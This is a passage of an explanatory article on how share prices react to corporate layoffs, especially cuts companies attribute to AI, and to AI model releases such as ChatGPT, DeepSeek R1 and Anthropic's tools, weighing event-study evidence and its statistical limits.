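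Companies also choose how prominently to announce a cut. Dennis Patten of Illinois State University and his co-authors studied 227 job-cutting operations at French listed companies between 2007 and 2012. They found that whether a company issued a press release depended partly on how much it needed to defend its legitimacy.

The share price reaction may even influence the reason a study records for a job cut. Capelle-Blancard and Couderc point out that most studies take these reasons from the press, and a journalist who has already seen the shares fall may be more inclined to describe the cut as a sign of trouble. The study would then find that troubled companies' shares fall, because the fall led the journalist to describe the companies as troubled.

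Stated reasons don't predict individual reactions well either. In Farber and Hallock's data, the reason, the decade and the presence of other company news together explain about 1% of the variation in share price reactions. Shares did slightly better after cuts with no recorded reason than after cuts attributed to reorganisation. In June 2022, Tesla gave an efficiency reason, overstaffing, when it said it would cut a tenth of its salaried staff, and its shares fell by about 4%. That August, the trading app Robinhood cut 23% of its staff and blamed inflation and the crypto crash, and its shares rose 15% the next day.

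### Evidence that doesn't rely on the stated reason

To separate layoffs from companies' reasons for making them, Guenzel and colleagues identified 111 chief executives who left because of death or illness, which is unlikely to be connected with a company's need for staff. In the following years, the annual chance of a layoff at their companies rose by five to ten percentage points compared with similar companies. Shares rose 2.61% on average when the new chief executives announced layoffs, but fell slightly when the comparison companies did.

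Guenzel and colleagues conclude that the previous chief executives had avoided dismissing people they knew, even when shareholders would have gained. Consistent with this, they find that chief executives make fewer layoffs the longer they have been in the job. Their study is the best evidence for the cost-saving reading, but it covers a small group of companies and cuts that were arguably overdue. Investors may also learn something about a new chief executive, as well as about costs, from that person's first layoffs.

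Rivals' share prices provide another test. If a cut only makes one company more efficient, its rivals' shares should fall slightly. If it reveals weak demand across the industry, their shares should fall along with the announcer's. *Rival Growth Prospects and Equity Prices*, a later version of the Cleveland working paper, finds that rivals' shares rose 0.44% on average when the announcer's shares rose, and fell 0.60% when the announcer's fell. It interprets this as evidence that job cuts reveal the industry's prospects. But shares in the same industry tend to move together, so some of this pattern would appear even if the cuts revealed nothing.

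Wertheim and Robinson's own test has a similar weakness. They studied 604 announcements from 1987 to 1994, with an average two-day reaction of about −1.2%, and separated the companies whose shares fell from those whose shares rose. In both groups, smaller companies had larger reactions, which they attributed to greater surprise. But small companies' shares also move more on days without news, so sorting companies by the direction of the move would produce the same result.

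Studies that compared companies by financial health have produced contradictory results. Worrell and his co-authors found that the shares of financially weak companies fell more than those of healthy companies, whereas Iqbal and Shetty (1995) found that they did better. Iqbal and Shetty had only 17 weak companies, so a few large price moves could have produced their result. Either finding makes sense in theory, because a job cut at a weak company may confirm investors' fears or raise their hopes of a recovery.

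*Layoff announcements and employment guarantee announcements* (Abraham, 2004) found that share prices also fell when companies promised not to cut jobs. Its sample included 63 companies that made such promises during the 1990s. This fits the view that investors value a company's freedom to cut jobs, even if they dislike what an actual cut reveals about the company.

### Later performance and chief executives' pay

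Returns in the first few days may differ from those over the following years. Of the long-run studies that Eshghi and Astvansh cite, one from 2011 found negative abnormal returns, and one from 2020 found higher returns three years after the cuts. Both are weak evidence, because with daily noise of 2%, a three-year study of 200 independent cuts could reliably detect an average effect only if it were about 11% or more.

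Company accounts give some support to both readings. One study that adjusted for industry trends found that companies had lower costs and better cash flow after layoffs, but also lower sales. The layoffs may not have caused the fall in sales, since managers may have cut jobs because they saw it coming.

Another part of the popular claim is that chief executives are paid more for cutting jobs. Marketplace's *For CEOs, it may pay to lay off* (2010) reported another finding by the Institute for Policy Studies, that chief executives of the 50 companies with the most layoffs earned 40% more in the previous year than the typical head of a large company. Hallock had found a similar gap in his data from 1987 to 1995, along with larger percentage raises. But large companies pay their chief executives more and also announce more layoffs. When he controlled for fixed differences between companies, in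 effect comparing each company with itself in other years, the extra pay disappeared.

The evidence on other kinds of reward is mixed. The University of Arkansas' *Layoffs and CEO Compensation*, a press release about a study of the 1990s, says that companies often cut or froze their chief executive's cash pay in a layoff year, though boards still rewarded the decision. Chief executives who hold share options gain if the share price rises, but the average price reaction suggests they can't count on this. Capelle-Blancard and Couderc note that managers who make mass layoffs are more likely to lose their own jobs.

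Chief executives' pay may affect layoffs rather than the other way round. *Payoffs for layoffs?* (2018) finds that chief executives who earned less than their peers were significantly more likely to announce layoffs the following year. Some may have hoped that a tough decision would earn them a raise, or weak results may have both held down their pay and led to the layoffs.

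## How do share prices react when a company says AI lets it cut jobs?

In the decades before companies attributed job cuts to AI, shares fell by a few tenths of a percent on average when companies announced cuts. Since 2023, more and more companies have made AI-linked cuts, meaning cuts that the company attributes wholly or partly to AI, whether or not AI caused them. The best-known figures on how investors react to these cuts come from Goldman Sachs, a bank, and CNBC, a business news channel, rather than from academic event studies. Both suggest that share prices fall, but neither shows that investors object to companies replacing workers with AI.

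### How many job cuts companies attribute to AI

The most widely quoted count of job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. US employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They cited AI as a reason for 142,393 of these cuts, or about 21% (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026). In the same months of 2025, they cited AI for 54,694 cuts.

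The Challenger report counts layoff announcements, drawing on state labor departments' data on mass layoffs, and doesn't separate cuts scheduled for the short term from later ones (CME Group, 2026). Challenger records the reason an employer gives but doesn't verify it.

The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. It was 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, and the sixteenfold rise from October to November was too fast to reflect improvements in AI. Much of November's figure probably comes from Procter & Gamble, which that month gave AI as one reason for its plan to have 20% to 30% fewer product-supply staff by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. Many of the Procter & Gamble jobs may not go for years.

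Other counts use wider definitions. Duarte's regularly updated *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (2025) draws on company disclosures, earnings calls and press reports. Its 2026 total was above 170,000 by 2 October, when Challenger's was about 120,000. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) includes Amazon, although Amazon attributed its most recent layoffs to cutting bureaucracy, according to Allwork.Space's *Yale Report* (2026).

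Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* counts technology layoffs that the company or the press attributes to AI. It includes cuts that replace people with AI, cuts that free money for AI investment, and cuts at companies whose markets AI has disrupted. These should affect share prices very differently. If AI does the work of the dismissed staff, the saving can go to shareholders, as in the earlier example where an extra 20 cents of dividend raised an $80 share to $84. If the company spends the saving on AI instead, the price rises only if investors expect the spending to pay off. If the company is cutting jobs because it is losing customers to AI, and expected growth drops from 3% to 2.5%, the same share falls to about $76 even with the extra 20 cents.

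### The Goldman Sachs analysis

In December 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts matched recent layoff announcements by listed companies with the companies' earnings reports and share prices. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reports that the shares fell 2% on average, and more when the company cited restructuring. HR Grapevine's *Companies who cut jobs for 'efficiency' underperforming market rivals, Goldman finds* describes the 2% as underperformance against the broader market. This underperformance is a simple abnormal return, calculated by assuming that every share has a β of 1.

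Clifford's article doesn't give the number of announcements or the length of the window, and the reliability of the 2% figure depends on both. If daily noise is 2% and the window is three days, 24 independent announcements are enough to detect an average fall of 2% four times out of five. A 30-day window would require about 235.

If the figure is sound, investors reacted much worse than they used to. Guenzel and colleagues found an average reaction of −0.3% for 2002 to 2020, and even cuts made in response to falling demand or financial trouble averaged −1.4% in Eshghi and Astvansh's meta-analysis. In the older studies, the average reaction to efficiency cuts was close to zero, which doesn't support the claim in both press accounts that investors used to reward restructuring before they began to punish it.

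The 2% figure also covers cuts not linked to AI. Goldman's analysts found that the recent increase in layoffs came mainly from companies giving "benign" reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation and new technology. *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a separate Goldman analysis of earnings calls from the third quarter of 2025, in which the economist Ronnie Walker found that managers attributed just above 15% of the layoffs they discussed to AI. AI-linked cuts were therefore probably a minority of the layoffs that the 2% is based on.

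Goldman's analysts think investors don't believe the benign reasons companies give for layoffs. They found that the companies announcing layoffs had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs that year than comparable companies in the same industries, and slower profit growth. If the analysts are right, the companies cut staff to offset rising interest costs and weaker profits, and investors recognized this.

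The accounting evidence suggests that many of these companies were under pressure, but investors could believe that AI allowed the job cuts and still sell the shares. A company might really be automating work and also be short of money, and the cuts might be the first sign of how serious the shortage was. Higher capital spending is ambiguous too, because a company adopting AI would also spend more. A better test would compare companies that blamed AI for their cuts with companies that had similar debts and profits but gave other reasons.

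### What CNBC's count can show

CNBC tracked 23 S&P 500 companies that had tied layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, down about 25% on average, according to Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026).

Shares fell at 13 of the 23 companies, which is weak evidence, because 23 tosses of a fair coin produce at least 13 heads about a third of the time. The 25% average fall also leaves out the ten companies whose shares did not fall. If those ten had gained 32.5% on average, the average change across all 23 would have been zero.

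Averaging only the shares that fell produces a large loss in almost any group. For a share with 2% daily noise, the return over the eight months from an announcement in September 2025 to mid-May 2026 has a standard deviation of about 26%. If such shares moved only by chance, those that fell would be down about 21% on average.

CNBC used raw price changes while the market was reaching record highs, so shares that fell trailed the market by more than their raw declines. If CNBC measured from the closing price on the announcement day, though, its count leaves out the immediate reaction, which is the part an event study measures.

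### Block and three companies whose shares fell

The most famous AI-linked job cut so far is Block's, the payments company behind Square and Cash App. Market Briefs singles out three companies from CNBC's reporting whose shares did badly, although one of them, the freelance marketplace Fiverr, isn't in the S&P 500.

| Company | Announcement | Size of the cut | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|---|
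| Block | 26 February 2026 | More than 4,000 of just over 10,000 jobs | +14% the next day |
| Salesforce | September 2025 | 4,000 jobs | −32% by mid-May 2026 |
| Nike | January 2026 | Nearly 800 distribution jobs | −35% by mid-May 2026 |
| Fiverr | September 2025 | 30% of staff | −54% by mid-May 2026 |

Block announced its cut after the stock exchange closed. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said a much smaller team using AI tools could "do more and do it better", and the shares rose 22% in after-hours trading, according to Reuters' *Jack Dorsey's Block to cut over 4,000 jobs as AI use expands* (2026). The next day's gain was smaller, at nearly 14% (Fortune, 2026). Adjusting for the overall market's movement that day would probably change this figure by only a percentage point or two. Even a share with daily noise of 5.3%, which Kothari and Warner found for the average US company, moves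 more than 10.4% on only about one ordinary day in twenty.

But Block also published its quarterly results and new forecasts on the evening of 26 February. The results were close to what analysts expected. Adjusted earnings were 65 cents a share against a forecast of 64, and revenue was $6.25 billion against a forecast of $6.29 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset* (2026).

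*Block Announces Major Workforce Reduction Under Strategic Restructuring* (Miller, 2026) reports that Block also forecast better results than analysts expected, with first-quarter gross profit of $2.8 billion rather than $2.72 billion and operating income of $600 million rather than $574 million. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of what a company sells, and that cost excludes most salaries. The job cut therefore can't explain much of the higher gross profit forecast, and some of the 14% rise must be a reaction to better business. Operating income is calculated after salaries, so that forecast may already include savings from the cut.

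Saini and Basil report that analysts at the bank Truist attributed the rise to hopes that a smaller workforce would improve profit margins. This is plausible, since Block also told investors to expect profits to grow 54% in 2026. But it is an opinion, and no calculation can divide the 14% rise between the job cut and the forecasts.

Investors had also heard about part of the cut in advance. On 7 February, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that Block was warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs. The surprise on 26 February was that the cut would be about four times as large.

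The other three price changes took place over months and can't be compared with Block's one-day change. Nike employs tens of thousands of people, and investors would not cut its value by a third because it dismissed 800 distribution workers. Market Briefs mentions that tariffs continue to put pressure on profit margins in the group.

For Salesforce, which sells business software, assuming 2% daily noise, a 32% fall over eight months is only slightly more than one standard deviation. Its shares were also exposed to a wider fear that AI would damage software companies. On the Monday of the week Block made its announcement, the Dow Jones index fell 1.66%, and Fortune reported that software shares did especially badly, amid viral essays about AI and mass layoffs. Fiverr may face a similar threat, since some of its customers could use AI instead of hiring a freelancer. If so, that threat could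 have caused both the job cut and the fall in the share price.

Measuring all four over one month would make them comparable but not precise. A share with 3% daily noise has a standard deviation of about 14% over 21 trading days, as large as Block's first-day gain.

### Why famous cases mislead about the average

Suppose 200 companies announce AI-linked cuts, the average reaction is −0.3%, and individual reactions have a standard deviation of 5.3%, as they did in Farber and Hallock's data for the 1990s. If the reactions follow a bell curve, the largest rise will be about 14% and the largest fall about 15%. Real share returns have more extreme values than a bell curve, so the actual extremes would probably be larger.

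A rise like Block's is therefore about what one would expect for the largest rise among 200 announcements, even if investors on average slightly dislike such announcements. Journalists write more about large price moves than small ones, so readers hear little about the many shares that barely moved. The same applies to Fiverr's 54% fall.

Block was also too unusual to be a good guide to other companies. It cut about 40% of its staff at once while its gross profit was growing 24% a year, and that growth made it hard for investors to read the cut as a sign of weak demand. The companies Goldman studied had slower profit growth than their peers, and a cut at a company like that gives investors much more reason to worry.

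### Is AI the real reason?

Critics call it "AI-washing" when a company blames AI for job cuts that have other causes. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, argued in January 2026 that naming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or past over-hiring, according to Sherwood News. Founder Reports repeats a survey claim that nearly six in ten companies admit to presenting financially motivated layoffs or hiring slowdowns as AI-driven, but this second-hand figure depends heavily on the wording of the survey question.

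Companies can also have reasons to cite AI that are unrelated to their own share price. Salesforce credited its Agentforce AI agents with replacing some of its support engineers, and it sells Agentforce to other companies, so the announcement also advertised its product. Managers may also prefer to blame a new technology rather than their own earlier hiring. The Goldman result therefore doesn't refute the charge of AI-washing. Managers might also expect the share price to fall whatever reason they give, and choose the one they think will cause the smallest fall.

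Later hiring is one way to check a company's claim that AI can do the work, since the company shouldn't need to fill the same jobs again if the claim is true. In May 2025 the Swedish payments company Klarna ended an AI-driven hiring freeze and began recruiting people so that customers could always speak to a human. This suggests Klarna had overestimated what AI could do for its customers, but not that it had made up its reason for the freeze.

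Walker's analysis of earnings calls gives some support to companies' claims that AI lets them cut jobs. Companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce cut job openings more sharply in 2025 than others did. However, companies that often discussed tariffs also cut openings disproportionately, and some planned to offset the cost of tariffs by investing in AI, so it is hard to tell whether cost pressure or AI removed a job.

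Block will be a good test of whether AI is the real reason for such job cuts. Its forecast for 2026 implies a gross profit of about $12.2 billion from just under 6,000 staff, or roughly $2 million per employee, up from about $1 million the year before. If Block maintains that for several years without hiring thousands of people again, critics will find it harder to say that AI was an excuse. They could still argue that Block had employed too many people in the first place, a charge Dorsey has already had to answer. Block's finance chief told Fortune (2026) that the cuts were due to AI's advances over the previous 18 months.

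Spending on AI is a second check, but high spending can mean either that AI has taken over work or that the company cut jobs to fund AI projects. Daniel Keum, a management professor at Columbia Business School, argues that the second is often the case. AI would then be the true reason for the cut, but the company would not yet be able to do the same work with fewer people. The faster growth in capital spending that Goldman found is consistent with this. Shareholders would gain only if the projects paid off, and TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026) cites research by the consultancy Gartner that found layoffs don't improve the return on AI investment.

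Researchers could also compare what companies tell the public with what they tell regulators. US employers generally have to notify state authorities before a mass layoff, and listed companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in their filings. If a company blamed AI in a press release but gave a different reason in its filings, that would be evidence of AI-washing. Block's explanation changed from an efficiency push to AI within three weeks, but the two are compatible, and the second announcement covered a much larger cut.

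Challenger's figures offer a hint that some companies now blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. AI-linked cuts across all industries rose by about 88,000 between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same period of 2026, while total cuts at technology companies rose by only about 25,000. For most of 2026, technology companies were the main ones citing AI. If they accounted for even a third of the increase in AI-linked cuts, or about 29,000, the cuts they attributed to other causes must have fallen. They may have relabeled some of those cuts as AI-linked, but older causes, such as over-hiring during the pandemic, may also have faded.

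Sceptics often point to the wider economy. Oxford Economics noted that productivity growth had not accelerated as it should if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, and the Yale Budget Lab found employment patterns largely unchanged from before AI. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data firm Lightcast, also said labor data don't show mass replacement. These findings are good evidence against mass replacement, but they can't show whether a particular company is telling the truth. The US has about 160 million people in work, and 142,393 cuts amount to less than 0.1% of them, so AI could have caused all of those cuts without visibly affecting national statistics.

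AI may also reduce employment in ways that layoff counts miss. According to Founder Reports, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high AI exposure has fallen about 13% since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same fields held steady or grew. Companies can cause a fall like that by hiring fewer beginners, without making any announcement that an event study could examine.

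AI and weak business may both contribute to the same job cuts. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a survey of managers, compares companies whose revenue had fallen in the past quarter and was expected to fall again with all other companies. At the struggling companies, 41.9% of managers expected AI tools to reduce their hiring of entry-level staff, compared with 28.5% elsewhere. For experienced staff, the figures were 41% and 22.6%. This pattern is hard to attribute to public relations, because the managers were answering a survey rather than addressing shareholders. Struggling companies seem more inclined to use AI to save on staff. Researchers comparing AI-linked cuts with other cuts in an event study would therefore have to match companies by recent revenue. Otherwise, they would mistake investors' worries about weak companies for doubts about AI.

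## Which companies gain and which lose when AI news arrives?

Companies choose when to announce job cuts and what reason to give, which makes the price reactions hard to interpret. But an insurer or a retailer doesn't choose when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a new model. If some shares rise and others fall that day, the difference is more likely to reflect what investors think AI will do to those companies than something their managers knew and investors didn't.

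To compare companies, researchers need to measure how much AI matters to each one before the news arrives. Some count the tasks that AI could do for a company's staff. Others look at how closely its share price has moved with the growth of AI use. Both methods show that investors distinguish between companies when AI news arrives, but in 2026 investors sold shares in some of the companies they had favored after ChatGPT's release.

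### Valuing an invention from a share price

Economists had already used event studies to value inventions. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, cite a 2017 study in which Kogan, Papanikolaou, Seru and Stoffman used share returns around the grant date to estimate what patents are worth to their owners. The US patent office announces grants every Tuesday, so the dates are known exactly and the company can't choose them.

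Kogan and his co-authors also had to allow for what investors already expected. They used a patent approval rate of 56%, so investors should have priced in 56% of a patent's value before the grant, and the reaction shows only the other 44%. If a grant raises a company's value by $10 million, the patent is worth about $23 million ($10 million divided by 0.44). This is the earlier formula, (1 − p) × V, with the approval rate as p.

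AI releases have no approval rate from which to estimate p, the probability investors gave the event beforehand. Unlike a patent, which belongs to one company, a new AI model affects thousands of companies that had no part in making it. Studies of AI news therefore mostly measure differences in how companies' shares react, and give little evidence of the advance's total value.

### Companies whose staff do work that ChatGPT could speed up

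OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, measured how much of each US company's work ChatGPT could affect. They had an OpenAI model rate 19,265 task descriptions from O*NET, a US database that lists about 22 tasks for each occupation. A task counted as exposed if a worker with a tool like ChatGPT could do it equally well in half the time or less. The ratings distinguished tasks that the chatbot could already speed up from those for which it would need extra software or the ability to process images.

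They then combined the task ratings into a score for each occupation and used millions of public employee profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, to find each company's mix of occupations. A company's score is roughly the share of its work that generative AI could speed up. Among the largest US companies, IBM scored highest. A high score doesn't show whether AI will help or hurt a company.

Eisfeldt and her co-authors sorted companies into five groups by exposure and built a portfolio called "Artificial Minus Human". It holds shares in the most exposed group and is short the least exposed group, which means selling borrowed shares to profit if they fall. The portfolio gains only if the most exposed companies do better than the least exposed.

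*The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values*, an earlier version of a study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), found that companies whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI outperformed less exposed ones by 0.44% a day in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The latest version puts the total gap at 5%. The gap was about as large among companies in the same industry, so it wasn't just technology companies beating the rest. It was larger for companies with more data of their own, which investors may have expected to make better use of AI.

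In real estate and leasing, companies more exposed to AI did significantly worse than less exposed ones, and the finance and transport industries lost value overall. Eisfeldt and her co-authors suggest that investors expected new companies to use AI to take business from existing ones. In construction and mining, where most work is physical, exposure made no significant difference.

The 5% is less certain than it looks because it comes from a single two-week period. On the day ChatGPT came out, the chair of the US central bank also signaled slower interest rate rises, and the S&P 500 rose about 3%. Exposed companies tend to have few physical assets and high share prices relative to what they own, and shares in such companies often react strongly to interest rates. Comparing companies within an industry doesn't remove this problem, because the more exposed companies in each industry also have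 these features.

If the portfolio's daily noise were 1%, it would gain or lose at least 5% by chance in about one two-week period in nine. If the noise were 0.5%, a move that large would happen less than once in 500 periods. Measuring the same portfolio's returns over about 200 earlier periods, as Cohn and colleagues recommend for studies of a single date, would show which noise figure is closer.

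### Did the ChatGPT gains last?

The gains didn't reverse in the first few months, and the portfolio was up more than 9% by the end of March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. In a talk transcribed in the Atlanta Fed's *The Economic Value of Generative AI* (2026), Schubert described a second rise when GPT-4 came out. Schubert added that investors would at some point anticipate such releases.

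Companies' later behavior suggests that the exposure scores measured something real. By the end of 2024, exposed companies were much more likely to ask for generative AI skills in job advertisements. They also hired fewer people for the most exposed roles. Hiring fell a lot where AI could do what Schubert calls core tasks, which are the main reason for employing someone, but not where it could do only supplemental tasks, such as taking notes or formatting documents.

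In the latest version of their paper, Eisfeldt and colleagues conclude that the evidence on hiring and profits supports the view that companies gained by replacing labor with AI. The exposure scores alone couldn't have shown this, because AI that makes staff more productive would also raise a company's value.

By 2026, though, investors had become much less sure that companies with exposed staff would gain. IBM, which had scored highest, lost 13% of its value in one day in February 2026 because of AI news. FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk* reports that the research firm Prometeia found investors' optimism about generative AI turning into caution or pessimism, particularly about service companies. The reaction to ChatGPT therefore lasted for months but not years. Investors may have judged exposure correctly in 2022 and later changed their minds about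 who would keep the benefit.

### Letting share prices show who is exposed

Task scores depend on a researcher's or an AI model's judgment of what AI can do. Borri and colleagues instead base their AI beta on how share prices move. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. From January 2024 to April 2026 it handled 380 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that AI models process), about 2% of world use.

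Each week they combined the growth in tokens, spending and active users into a single index of growth in AI use. They then fitted each share's returns over the previous 13 weeks to this index and to the market's return. A company has a positive AI beta if its shares did unusually well, relative to the market, in weeks when AI use grew unusually fast.

Every week they sorted the companies into five groups of about 680 by AI beta and recorded the returns over the following week. The group with the highest betas beat the group with the lowest by 0.604 percentage points a week, which compounds to about 37% a year.

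The gap was wider around new model releases. High-beta shares led by an average of 1.7% across 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The gap began to open before the release. Measured from five days before, it reached about 3.5%. Investors may have heard about the models early or guessed that they were coming. Shares reacted less to 36 releases by other developers.

In weeks without a major release the gap was still 34.3 basis points, more than half its usual size.

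The ranking of companies by AI beta is surprising. Among S&P 500 companies, AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, had the highest average AI beta, and the vaccine maker Moderna had the lowest. Data-storage and power companies were near the top, along with the travel company Expedia. AMD, which makes AI chips, was near the bottom, and the average for the technology industry was close to zero.

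Investors may know something about AI and these companies that isn't obvious, but some of the ranking is probably luck. Each beta is estimated from 13 weekly returns, and when a few hundred uncertain estimates are ranked, the highest and lowest tend to have the largest errors. The top and bottom groups also contain the most volatile shares, which is what we would expect if many companies were there by chance.

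*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* offers some evidence that such betas are informative. It calculates a similar beta from the use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step work with software tools. Companies with a higher agent beta were more likely to mention AI agents in official filings over the next six months. The link was real but small, with a one-standard-deviation increase in beta raising the chance by 1.39 percentage points.

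### Why two boom years are not enough

Borri and colleagues' share price data cover 108 weeks, from March 2024 to March 2026. The 0.6% weekly gap has a standard error of about 0.2%, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.0%. A gap of 0.2% a week amounts to about 11% a year, but at this level of noise, reliably detecting it would take about 18 years of data.

During these years, AI use on OpenRouter grew a thousandfold and chipmakers' shares rose sharply. When Borri and colleagues removed the semiconductor industry's returns before estimating AI betas, the gap shrank from 0.60% to 0.35%. When they also adjusted for the usual influences on returns, it was no longer statistically significant. The gap was only about 0.1% a week in other developed countries, and in China it was slightly negative and not significant.

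If the gap in returns is real, it could be a reward for holding shares that would lose most when AI disappoints, in which case investors should expect it to continue. If instead AI advanced faster than investors expected for two years, the extra return will end when their forecasts catch up.

A 37% yearly gap is too large to be mainly a reward for risk, since US shares overall have beaten safe bonds by well under 10% a year over the long run. More likely, investors kept being surprised. But the sample contains no long AI slump, so it can't show how much high-beta shares lose in one, and estimating the proper reward for holding them requires that figure.

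### How one advance helps some companies and hurts others

Suppose an insurer pays a software company $20 million a year to run its claims system. The software company spends $12 million a year, mostly on salaries, to provide this service. Then an AI developer releases an agent that does the same work for $5 million a year and costs the developer $3 million a year to provide. With the 8% discount rate and 3% growth rate used earlier, each extra dollar of yearly profit adds $20 to a company's value.

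| Company | Change in yearly profit | Change in value | Change in value if competition passes the insurer's saving to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | +$15 million | +$300 million | $0 |
| Software company | −$8 million | −$160 million | −$160 million |
| AI developer | +$2 million | +$40 million | +$40 million |
| All three | +$9 million | +$180 million | −$120 million |

The total in the third column is positive because the work now costs $3 million instead of $12 million. But if every insurer can buy the same agent, insurers will cut prices to compete for customers until the saving is gone. Policyholders then gain $15 million a year, and the three companies together are worth $120 million less. The stock market can therefore fall on news of an AI advance that makes people better off.

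If the developer is unlisted, as Anthropic was until November 2026, share indexes reflect the software company's loss but not the developer's $40 million gain.

### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best at a fraction of the training cost. This was good news for companies that wanted to use AI cheaply, but potentially bad news for those selling AI models or the chips to run them.

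*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) measures returns for both likely users and suppliers of generative AI. It classes US companies as likely users if they used words related to generative AI in their 2023 or 2024 earnings calls. Over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January 2025, likely users gained 1.2% more than the other companies, after adjusting for the market's movement and for company size and type. Zhao estimates that this gain was worth about $200 billion across the 733 likely users. AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an average cumulative abnormal return of −4.6%.

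Nvidia's fall was the most dramatic. Its shares dropped 17% on 27 January, cutting its value by about $600 billion, and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%. Investors apparently feared that companies would need fewer chips if good models could be trained so cheaply. But cheaper AI could also lead people to use so much more of it that demand for chips would rise. By July 2025 Nvidia was worth more than it had been before the fall.

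DeepSeek published the model a week before Nvidia's shares collapsed, which is hard to reconcile with the view that prices reflect public information at once. Over the weekend before the collapse, its app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. A study with a two-day window starting at the release would have missed the collapse. Zhao chose a window that ends when Google searches for DeepSeek peaked, which captures the reaction but comes close to choosing the dates after seeing the result.

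Zhao found that the likely users showed no unusual return in the six days before the release, and that companies that had talked about tariffs, another big topic that month, showed no similar gain. Companies short of money gained more than others, as they should if the benefit was a cheaper model. So did companies with reason to worry about sending private data to an outside AI provider, because they could run R1 on their own computers. These patterns fit the theory well, but companies that talk about AI on their earnings calls may differ from others in ways that Zhao's checks don't cover.

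Openness may matter for other releases too. Björkegren found that long-term bond yields tended to move in opposite directions after open and closed releases.

### The sell-offs of early 2026

In early 2026, companies that sell software and office services came under pressure. In late January, Anthropic launched Cowork Plugins, which adapt its AI assistant to particular kinds of office work. Within days, software shares were falling so fast that the press called the drop the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", or programs that customers rent over the internet. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), which examines whether AI agents change companies' choice between buying software and writing their own, cites reports of the drop dated 4 and 6 February.

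According to *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Green, Li and Papanikolaou (2026) found that companies whose products are easier to deliver digitally did worse than others around the launch. This nearly reverses the ChatGPT result, in which information and computing companies were among the winners.

The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* quotes *The Economist*'s estimate that software shares had fallen to a third below their recent peak. Shares can fall this far even if investors don't expect software companies to go out of business soon. In the earlier example, an $80 share falls by a third, to about $53, if investors cut their forecast of yearly dividend growth from 3% to 0.5% and leave next year's dividend unchanged. Because prices can fall this far before a company loses any customers, steady sales at software companies are not yet evidence that investors were wrong.

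IBM's shares fell 13% on 23 February after Anthropic promoted its Claude Code tool as a way to modernize programs written in COBOL. Banks and insurers still run many of their main systems on this decades-old language, often on IBM's machines, and pay IBM and others to maintain them. In theory the news should have hurt the companies that do the maintenance and helped those that pay for it.

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, tested this with 31 companies. Over the three days centered on 24 February, eight companies that service old systems lost 6.4% relative to a benchmark of seven large software and technology companies. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies, which should have gained, lost 2.6%. Gong calls the exercise exploratory.

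The figures are sensitive to the choice of window. Without 23 February, the service companies' loss shrinks to 0.9% and the financial companies have a small gain, so nearly all of the effect came on the day of IBM's fall. The reactions of eight similar companies on one day also aren't independent. If the noise in their reactions has a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error is about 1.7 times the one Gong reports. The service companies' loss is still about 2.6 times that larger standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

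The 6.4% loss is measured against software companies, whose shares investors were selling at the same time for similar reasons, so the service companies' true loss was probably larger. The drop in financial shares is harder to explain. Investors may not have believed that banks would save much on their old systems, or they may have been reacting to something else that day.

They did have something else to react to, an essay that the research firm Citrini had published on Substack and described as a scenario, not a forecast. It imagines a 2026 in which AI lets companies lay off many office workers, and profits and share prices at first reach records. The laid-off workers then spend less, and consumer businesses begin to suffer. The essay calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that national statistics count but that doesn't reach most people. The Kent Clark Center names the essay as one catalyst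 of the sell-off.

The essay is an unusual subject for an event study because it contained more argument than news. If prices already reflected all public information, a story about the future should not have moved them. It may have persuaded investors to take seriously a possibility they had ignored, or given already nervous investors a reason to sell. Because the essay overlapped with Anthropic's COBOL news, nobody can say how much of the fall in IBM or in financial shares each caused.

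Finance professors were less alarmed than investors. In March the Kent Clark Center asked its panel whether an AI productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce the share prices of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% of the answers were "uncertain", 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. One panelist, Anil Kashyap of the University of Chicago, thought large organizations could not plausibly react nearly as fast as they do in the Citrini scenario.

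### Why the whole market barely moves

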